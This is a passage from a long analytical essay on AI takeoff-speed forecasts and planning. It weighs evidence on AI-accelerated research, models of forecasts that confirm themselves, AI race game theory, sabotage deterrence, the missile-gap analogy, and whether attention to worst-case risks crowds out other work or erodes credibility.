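Karthik Tadepalli first published an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that METR ruled out computing power for training as the main cause of the acceleration, but not computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, twice the usual amount would by itself make total progress 1.24 times as fast. In Cotra's formula, it would halve the labour speed-up needed for a doubling, from nine-fold to 4.5-fold. Tadepalli's point could therefore greatly reduce the share of the acceleration attributed to AI, but extra experiments on this scale could not explain the whole doubling.

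He also doubts the employees' reports. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98 percent of its researchers before giving up its best models. (This assumes that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so going seven times as fast would take 49 times as many people.) OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure excludes the help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2, so the speed-up over working without AI must be larger, though probably far below 12 times. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also concluded that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly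 because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recent return to the front of the field as a reason to doubt that AI-driven research is already decisive. If it were, he argues, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. He concedes that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

The share of research that AI does is easier to measure than how much AI speeds research up. Chan and colleagues cite both the 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development that needed only high-level supervision in August and an OpenAI report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. But if AI did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest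 at their old pace, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up requires AI to help a great deal with the remaining 74 percent.

### Skills outside AI research

Even an AI that is superhuman at AI research might not lead quickly to AI that is superhuman at everything. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually dispute this step, because they expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold AI back. METR studied only research inside one AI company, so its findings should not change their minds on this point.

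In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replies to a critic who told him that most of the work in AI is turning fuzzy goals into measures that a system can't cheat on. Patel argues that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that better learning methods tend to carry over between fields, as the transformer did after researchers invented it for translation.

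Patel also commissioned a study of models' initial training on large bodies of text, using data sets and designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which took no expertise in other fields. This answer is convincing where useful text already exists or AI can generate it, but less so for skills that people learn mostly by acting and waiting for results, such as managing a hospital.

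### How far physical experiments slow things down

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues that no amount of intelligence can remove the time that physical experiments take. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), an agent looks for improvements by testing one idea after another. With probability β it picks the best available idea, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the ideas are good. A more intelligent agent with β_h finds its next good idea faster than a less intelligent one with β_l by a factor of

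M = [β_h + (1 − β_h)r] / [β_l + (1 − β_l)r]

Suppose β is 0.9 for the better agent and 0.1 for the other. If half of the ideas are good, the better agent is 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is good, it is 8.3 times as fast, and it can never be more than 9 times as fast. Intelligence saves the most time when there are many bad ideas to avoid, but each test still takes as long. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as on a computer.

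The ceiling follows partly from Luuk's assumptions. A smarter agent in the model can't design a test that answers several questions at once. More importantly, Luuk begins with an AI that is already superintelligent and asks how quickly it could gain dangerous power over the world. The argument doesn't limit how fast AI becomes superintelligent through software research, and Luuk concedes that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. Luuk also calls a takeoff fast only if it takes minutes to a couple of weeks, so a six-month takeoff would be slow by Luuk's definition. The paper mainly supports expecting medicine and manufacturing to lag behind AI companies' own systems.

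### Planning with unstable forecasts

When something happens that a model gave less than a 4 percent chance, a planner should trust the model less. Suppose before November she was 80 percent sure the AI Futures Project's model was roughly right, and the alternatives together implied a 30 percent chance of a speed-up this large. If she accepts METR's figure, her confidence should fall to about 35 percent. It should fall less if she thinks the measurement may be wrong.

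Lifland and colleagues had trouble finding a replacement for the model. They considered several explanations for its failure but could not reach strong conclusions. One of their new estimates keeps the old model and its settings but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's figure for AI's contribution. Its median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. This method relies on the few simulations that happened to match the figure, even though the model that produced them may be faulty. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their rough agreement is only mildly reassuring, since several of them use figures from Anthropic and the three methods in the August update had also agreed.

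Other forecasters have made similar mistakes. In January 2026, when the best model could manage five-hour software tasks, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Forecasters have also overestimated progress, as the AI Futures Project found when it compared *AI 2027* with what happened in 2025.

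These errors are a good reason to use wide ranges, as Ord does for timelines, but they don't show that planners know nothing. Options A, B and C prepare for a sudden takeoff, a gradual one and a mixture. If a planner can say only that the probability of a sudden takeoff is between 15 and 65 percent, C is at most 2.6 points of expected value worse than the best option anywhere in that range, while B can be 9 points worse and A almost 22. Even if she cautiously assumes the highest probability in her range, she should choose C, which is worth 40.2 points at 65 percent, compared with 37 for A and 31.3 for B. If she allowed any probability up to 100 percent, the same caution would lead her to A, as maximin does, so even her limited knowledge is enough to change the plan.

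The November news might reasonably move the whole range upwards without settling the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

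Planners will also have to review the evidence more often than governments usually do. Sarma and colleagues recommend that they choose observable triggers for reconsidering their assumptions, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The share of Anthropic's work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose so steeply between March and August that a government reviewing the figures once a year could miss when its trigger was met.

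## Whether preparing for a sudden takeoff makes one more likely

A planner's preparations may change the probability of a sudden takeoff, which the calculations so far have treated as fixed. Companies and governments decide how fast to develop AI, and they react to what others say and do. If preparing for a sudden takeoff makes them hurry, a sudden takeoff becomes more likely.

### A forecast that confirms itself

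Plan A, which prepares for a sudden takeoff, scores 30 if takeoff is sudden and 50 if it is gradual. Plan C, the mixed plan, scores 22 and 74. Suppose that choosing A would make the probability of a sudden takeoff 0.8, because rivals would react to it, while choosing C would make it 0.6. A planner who doesn't know this estimates the probability at 0.8 and treats it as fixed. She calculates

EV(A) = 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34

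EV(C) = 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 74 = 32.4

and chooses A. The probability is then 0.8, just as she thought, so she sees her forecast confirmed. But C would have yielded 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 74, or 42.8. She gave up 8.8 points while believing that she had gained 1.6.

A colleague who started from 0.6 would calculate 38 for A and 42.8 for C. He would choose C, and his forecast would also come true. Each forecast is accurate once someone acts on it, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which planner chose better.

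The remedy is to use a separate probability for each plan:

EV(a) = Σ p(s | a) × v(a, s)

where p(s | a) is the probability of scenario s if the planner chooses option a. The effect doesn't have to be large. If A leads to a probability of 80 percent, C is the better plan as long as it brings the probability below about 77 percent. If A leads to 95 percent, C has to bring it below about 83 percent.

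Maximin can't account for this effect, because it ignores probabilities. A maximin planner would even reject a treaty that cut the chance of a sudden takeoff from 80 percent to 5 percent, if the treaty also made the outcome of a sudden takeoff one point worse for her.

### How a plan could backfire

A planner might speed up takeoff just by publicising self-improvement as a path to power, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord feared. Something similar may have happened in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that spread among US policymakers after the release of ChatGPT in 2022: human-level AI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. (The second idea confuses takeoff speed with how abruptly human-level AI arrives.) Policymakers concluded that they had to stop China from building it first.

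The article names CSET and RAND among the organisations that appear to have shaped this thinking. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that is also Transformer's main funder. So people who worried about advanced AI may have helped make the case for racing. It is less clear that this sped up AI development, since the main policy that followed restricted China's access to advanced chips, which slows one of the competitors.

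A planner might also race to be first so that someone careful leads. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy supply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing human-level AI before authoritarian states do.

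Some hope that a careful leader can use its lead to slow down at the dangerous point. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind this plan also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, and other states want above all to survive, those states have a strong reason to stop the leader by force. A race would also make people more likely to lose control of the technology. Anthropic's history shows how hard it is to judge such plans. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, and METR has now found that Anthropic is improving its own models about twice as fast as before. Nobody knows whether AI would be advancing more slowly if Anthropic did not exist.

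Finally, preparation can provoke rivals who see it as a bid for dominance. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so. There is a little direct evidence that American policy affects the debate in China, though it is one person's remark, reported second-hand by Transformer. When the US government published an AI plan in 2025 that began by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

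### What race models assume and find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that researchers still use. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

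A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

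s = μ/(en)

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 1. At this value, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Probability of disaster | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
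| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every row, while more teams make it more dangerous here. Surprisingly, teams take the greatest precautions when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. When they know everyone's capabilities, the leader can see when a rival is close behind and cuts precautions to stay ahead. Planners who fear a sudden takeoff usually want to watch competitors closely, but in this model that knowledge adds to the danger.

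The same model can be used to test the idea of a careful leader. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the risk is 50 percent. A third team like the others would raise it to 67 percent. If the third team instead always took full precautions and the other two knew it, it would win fewer than 4 percent of the races, the others would cut their precautions slightly, and the risk would stay at about 50 percent. To do much good, a careful team would need to be much more capable than its rivals, or to persuade them to be less hostile.

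Armstrong and colleagues modelled precautions rather than takeoff speed. Their results apply to speed only if going slowly is one of the precautions, as it would be for a company that stopped to test each system before using it to build the next. They also assumed that one winner takes everything.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, looked at the choice between careful and accelerated development by two countries. Let W be the payoff for arriving first and L the payoff for arriving second. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c from the added risk. A careful country facing an accelerating one still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival then pays when

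(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Otherwise they are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to be careful but also for both to race. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, so a race can start even in this safer game if one country believes the other is already racing.

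Expecting a sudden takeoff can move countries from one game to the other. Suppose x is 0.3 and c is 10, so that a country does better by racing if W − L is above 50. If leaders come to share Chan and colleagues' worry that a modest lead could become decisive, they might raise their estimate of W − L from 40 to 80. Restraint would then no longer be stable, even though the technology had not changed.

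Timelines matter as well. In another version of the model, the countries choose a policy and keep to it through many rounds, and human-level AI arrives in each round with probability q. Mutual care is then stable if

[q/(1 − q)] × [(0.5 − x)(W − L) − c] < g

where g is how much more a country earns in a round from careful development than from accelerating alone, while AI has not yet arrived. With W − L at 80 and g at 1, mutual care lasts only if q is below one in seven. Countries that think human-level AI is close have less to gain from waiting.

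Abraham and colleagues assumed that the two countries have the same information and the same payoffs. They also left out the chance that a country could do well by coming second and copying the leader, which would make racing less attractive. They recommended ways for each country to verify that the other is holding back. Verification requires more information, whereas less information was better in the earlier model. The results are compatible because knowing that a rival has kept a promise is different from knowing how far behind it is.

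RAND's later model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), began with a single choice by the United States and China. Cooperation gave the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium was for each country to sabotage the other. Root then added AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each made competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is unusual, because in many repeated games players cooperate for fear of later punishment. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

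*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* also found that pausing is in each country's own interest if losing control would do enough harm. Racing was most attractive when the countries were nearly level, and when they were confident that superintelligence was possible. In some cases the leading country paused while the other raced to overtake it.

The models suggest that what planners say about a sudden takeoff strongly affects whether countries race or hold back. Warning that everyone might lose control raises c and favours restraint, while warning that the first country to reach takeoff will dominate the rest raises W − L and favours a race. People who describe an intelligence explosion often give both warnings.

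### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the effects of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. They warned that the rhetoric alone might encourage developers to neglect safety and governance and might increase the risk of conflict, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there was an arms race in military AI, but similarly warns that competitors who believed in one might cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

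China's own documents give only weak support to the idea that it is racing to build human-level AI. An article in Transformer found no mention of human-level AI or superintelligence in China's main AI strategy, which focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The article also reports that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for human-level AI, and that one official later decided this was just a sales pitch. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, but the article found no move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, which a state-led effort on that scale would need.

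Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration, and used the rivalry to argue for building data centres faster and relaxing copyright rules. If such arguments succeed, they can speed up AI development even when the people making them mainly want lighter regulation.

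### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to deter states from racing for dominance, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by covertly spoiling model training runs, and could go as far as physically attacking data centres.

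*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates a prediction and a recommendation that readers often confuse. The prediction is that China would sabotage an American project and that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The recommendation is to strengthen this standoff so that both countries develop AI slowly and safely. Someone can accept the prediction and still think it unwise to base policy on it.

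In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr rejects the policy. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that spies would rarely know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Finally, he points out that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. This last objection is especially serious here, because a country that fears sabotage would then have a reason to make its takeoff as short and secret as possible.

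Mazarr also thinks the proposal depends on a sudden takeoff that is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly over thousands of small steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest. The political scientist James Fearon supports part of this view in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He doubts that very advanced AI could reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. But in the same collection Karl Mueller argues that leaders who wrongly expect a rival to gain such a power within months may attack to prevent it.

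Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each gathers better intelligence and makes its own society harder to damage. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. That investment could restart the competition he wants to calm, since a rival might see no difference between an effort to keep up and an effort to win.

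### The missile gap

The United States has acted before on a forecast that a rival was about to pull ahead. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket developed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready for use in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting about how fast his factories could produce missiles. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

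American spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, but from August 1960 satellites covered much more of it. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead. The true number may have been as low as four.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the new administration still sped up missile production. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 41 submarines that could carry another 656 missiles. The Soviet Union also expanded its forces, and by the early 1970s it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

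In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also said that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. If he was right, American preparations for a large Soviet missile force helped to create one. The Soviet Union had other reasons to build missiles, though, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

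The comparison with AI understates the risk of preparing for a sudden takeoff in some ways and overstates it in others. Photographs could settle whether the Soviet missiles existed, but they can't show how fast a future takeoff will be, and as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A mistaken fear about AI could therefore last longer. Unlike missiles, AI could also help design its successors, so an American effort to hurry AI could accelerate itself even if no rival responded. On the other hand, an AI that escaped control would threaten the country that built it, which gives rivals a stronger shared reason to hold back. Planners who expect a sudden takeoff may also be right, whereas the agencies were wrong about the Soviet Union.

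### How much influence a planner has

Warning of a sudden takeoff can also make one less likely. Suppose that choosing A alarmed developers into slowing down, which lowered the probability of a sudden takeoff to 0.3, while under C it stayed at 0.6. A would then be worth 44 points and C 42.8. If takeoff turned out to be gradual, people might accuse the planner of raising a false alarm, even though her warning had helped make it gradual.

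Some evidence suggests that warnings can work this way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* cites polls showing public concern about extinction and a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. People inside AI companies have since asked governments to help pace development. But the letter did not produce a pause, and it is much harder to measure a change in the speed of development than a rise in concern.

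Many preparations also do not speed up AI development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose measures that aim neither to win the AI race nor to restrict its pace. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however AI develops. Preparing hospitals to work without the internet, or ministries to handle a major AI incident, gives foreign governments very little reason to speed up their own AI development.

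Defensive measures can still look threatening if rivals can't tell what they are for. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them from attack, but a country planning a secret dash to superintelligence would do the same. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI often work the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as separate hardware for military systems, that would make the difference visible.

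Sarah Kreps, another contributor, questions whether more speed is always worse. She thinks the greatest danger may come from a long period in which states don't know how close their rivals are, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Her argument concerns the time before human-level AI arrives, so it is mostly about timelines. It also depends on the race being open. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who also contributed, argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security.

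Perhaps the most important reply is that developers would race anyway, for commercial reasons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a text that calls the stronger forms of the contest between the United States and China largely a fiction, and describes the real race as one among companies based mainly in the United States. These companies want customers and investors, and few would slow down because a safety researcher stopped writing about intelligence explosions. If so, the probability of a sudden takeoff is nearly the same whichever plan most planners choose, and the ordinary calculation is good enough.

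The assumption that preparing for a sudden takeoff doesn't change its odds is good enough for a foundation deciding which safety research to fund, or for a city preparing its hospitals, but it may not be for the US government. A president who announced a national project to reach superintelligence first could change China's plans, American regulation and the amount of money available to the companies at once. In the example with plans A and C, an effect of just over three percentage points was enough to make the mixed plan better.

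## Whether attention to the worst case crowds out other work

Preparing for a sudden takeoff could do harm even if it didn't change the speed of AI development, because the same people and money might have prevented other harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, and Price wrote partly to answer them. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" policy discussion that September, and wrote that this had happened at least once a year since the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

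The complaint combines three claims. Talk of catastrophe may make the public worry less about present harms. It may draw money and researchers away from gradual risks. And if the predicted disaster doesn't come, people may stop listening to those who warned of it. Most of the evidence concerns catastrophic risk in general and doesn't distinguish sudden takeoff from gradual takeoff.

### Public concern

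In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether frightening headlines make people care less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

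One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about survival changed the ratings.

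| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but mostly did not reduce their concern about present harms. The only sign of distraction was a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). The fall did not recur in Study 3, where the results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate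 harms than existential ones.

These are survey opinions given after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might affect people differently. More importantly, participants rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. A foundation with a fixed budget has to spend less on one harm to spend more on another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted, but not as evidence about funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

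There is a little evidence on what experts choose to talk about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Existential risk accounted for 209 of them, more than employment (120) or the effects of AI on human relationships (98), but slightly fewer than the two combined. However, one podcast is a poor guide to what legislators discuss.

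### Money and researchers

The available data can't show whether work on the worst case takes money or researchers away from work on gradual risks. The most direct figures, from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), cover papers and people but not money. The group estimated that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. (An AI is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of its developers or users.) It also compared the more than 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft with the roughly 125 researchers working on alignment and existential risk at all companies combined.

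The second comparison is rough. The figure of 125 is a quarter of the 500 such researchers that a 2022 post projected worldwide by 2025. The AI Futures Project is also a party to the dispute, since it expects a fast takeoff. If its figures are approximately right, worst-case research was the much smaller field in 2025. But its researchers might otherwise have studied job losses or surveillance.

To measure crowding out, researchers would need to know what funders and scientists would have done otherwise. They could compare foundations that took up catastrophic risk after 2022 with similar ones that did not, and see whether the first group cut its other AI grants. They would also have to sort projects by the takeoff speed they are meant for. This is harder than separating work on bias from work on misalignment, because some projects, such as a method for detecting deception by AI systems,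 could be useful however long takeoff lasts.

Experts' worries, at least, are spread across several risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, each of whom chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27 percent), the centralisation of power (24 percent) and disinformation (22 percent). If the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5 percent of experts would have chosen each area. Funders may still divide their money quite differently from how experts rank these risks.

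How much crowding out matters depends on leverage. Suppose each extra dollar spent on the sudden case takes d dollars from the gradual case. The extra spending does good overall if

value of a dollar in the sudden case > d × value of a dollar in the gradual case

where both values already include the probability of the case. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, work on the sudden case was worth 25 times as much, so the spending would be worthwhile even if every dollar came from gradual risks. With the steepest S-curve, work on the gradual case was worth 100 times as much, and the spending would be worthwhile only if less than a cent of each dollar came from there. Someone can therefore admit complete crowding out and still defend preparing for a sudden takeoff, but only by defending the estimate of leverage too.

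Attention to the worst case seems most likely to crowd out other work among AI safety specialists, because there are few of them and Ord suspects them of betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it. A government has more room to both prepare for the worst case and do other work, unless it follows maximin and spends everything on the first of the many hazards Sunstein describes.

### False alarms

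Much of the evidence on whether false alarms reduce credibility comes from tornado warnings. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false by this definition.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They estimated that a tornado would kill between 12 and 29 percent more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This is indirect evidence that people ignored warnings, because Simmons and Sutter measured casualties rather than how people responded.

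Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false-alarm rates affect behaviour. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), which used interviews with households within a month of a storm, found that a county's false-alarm rate predicted whether people took protective action. The rate didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were, which makes it harder to explain the result by a conscious loss of trust. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found no link between actual false-alarm rates and protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

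Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but they then risk missing real disasters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that tornado forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a warning, and that they now miss more tornadoes and give residents less time. Missed disasters also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) reports that people later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe justified, although the feared eruption never came, whereas failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism.

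This evidence supports taking the risk of false alarms seriously, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI. Tornado-prone counties get many warnings that expire quickly, whereas warnings about takeoff are rare and last for years, and people can argue indefinitely about whether a prediction was wrong or merely early. Residents can also see that some tornado warnings are right, but nobody has yet seen a takeoff. Finally, the Weather Service has no product to sell, whereas Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on the company's accelerating research. The report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

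*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports experiments in which people who saw the probability of a tornado understood the danger better and trusted the warning more than people who saw only the usual outline of the warned area. The same probably applies to forecasts about AI. On Mowshowitz's estimate, an adviser who tells a minister that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 is more likely than not to be wrong. The adviser would risk much less credibility by giving the chance as 40 percent and recommending measures that are justified at that probability.

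### Restricting who may hold powerful models

Worst-case measures could also do harm even if they took no money or attention from other work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and reject the idea of a sudden takeoff.

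They mainly argue against what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They prefer resilience, meaning making society better able to absorb shocks and limit the damage.

Restrictions can weaken resilience in several ways. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, hospitals and banks will build on the same few models, and attackers can use a flaw in one against all of its customers. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. Network defenders may also lose access to models that would help them find weaknesses in their systems, while determined attackers train their own models. And if someone steals or leaks a restricted model, a country that relied on restriction has few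 other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that spreading powerful models widely, though it could help resilience, would make a superintelligence harder to control.

They therefore doubt that policymakers can compromise between the two views on every policy. They also reject weighting the scenarios by probability, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base the numbers on, and forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Instead they recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. They want governments to avoid restricting freedom on grounds that people can reasonably reject, and to spend money on reducing uncertainty, for example by studying how criminals use AI.

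In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe many of their proposals, such as incident reporting and early-warning systems, as "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens. Even these can have some regret in the decision-theoretic sense, since the money might have done more elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend cautiously promoting open models while being ready to change course, though they expect this to help only if AI remains a normal technology.

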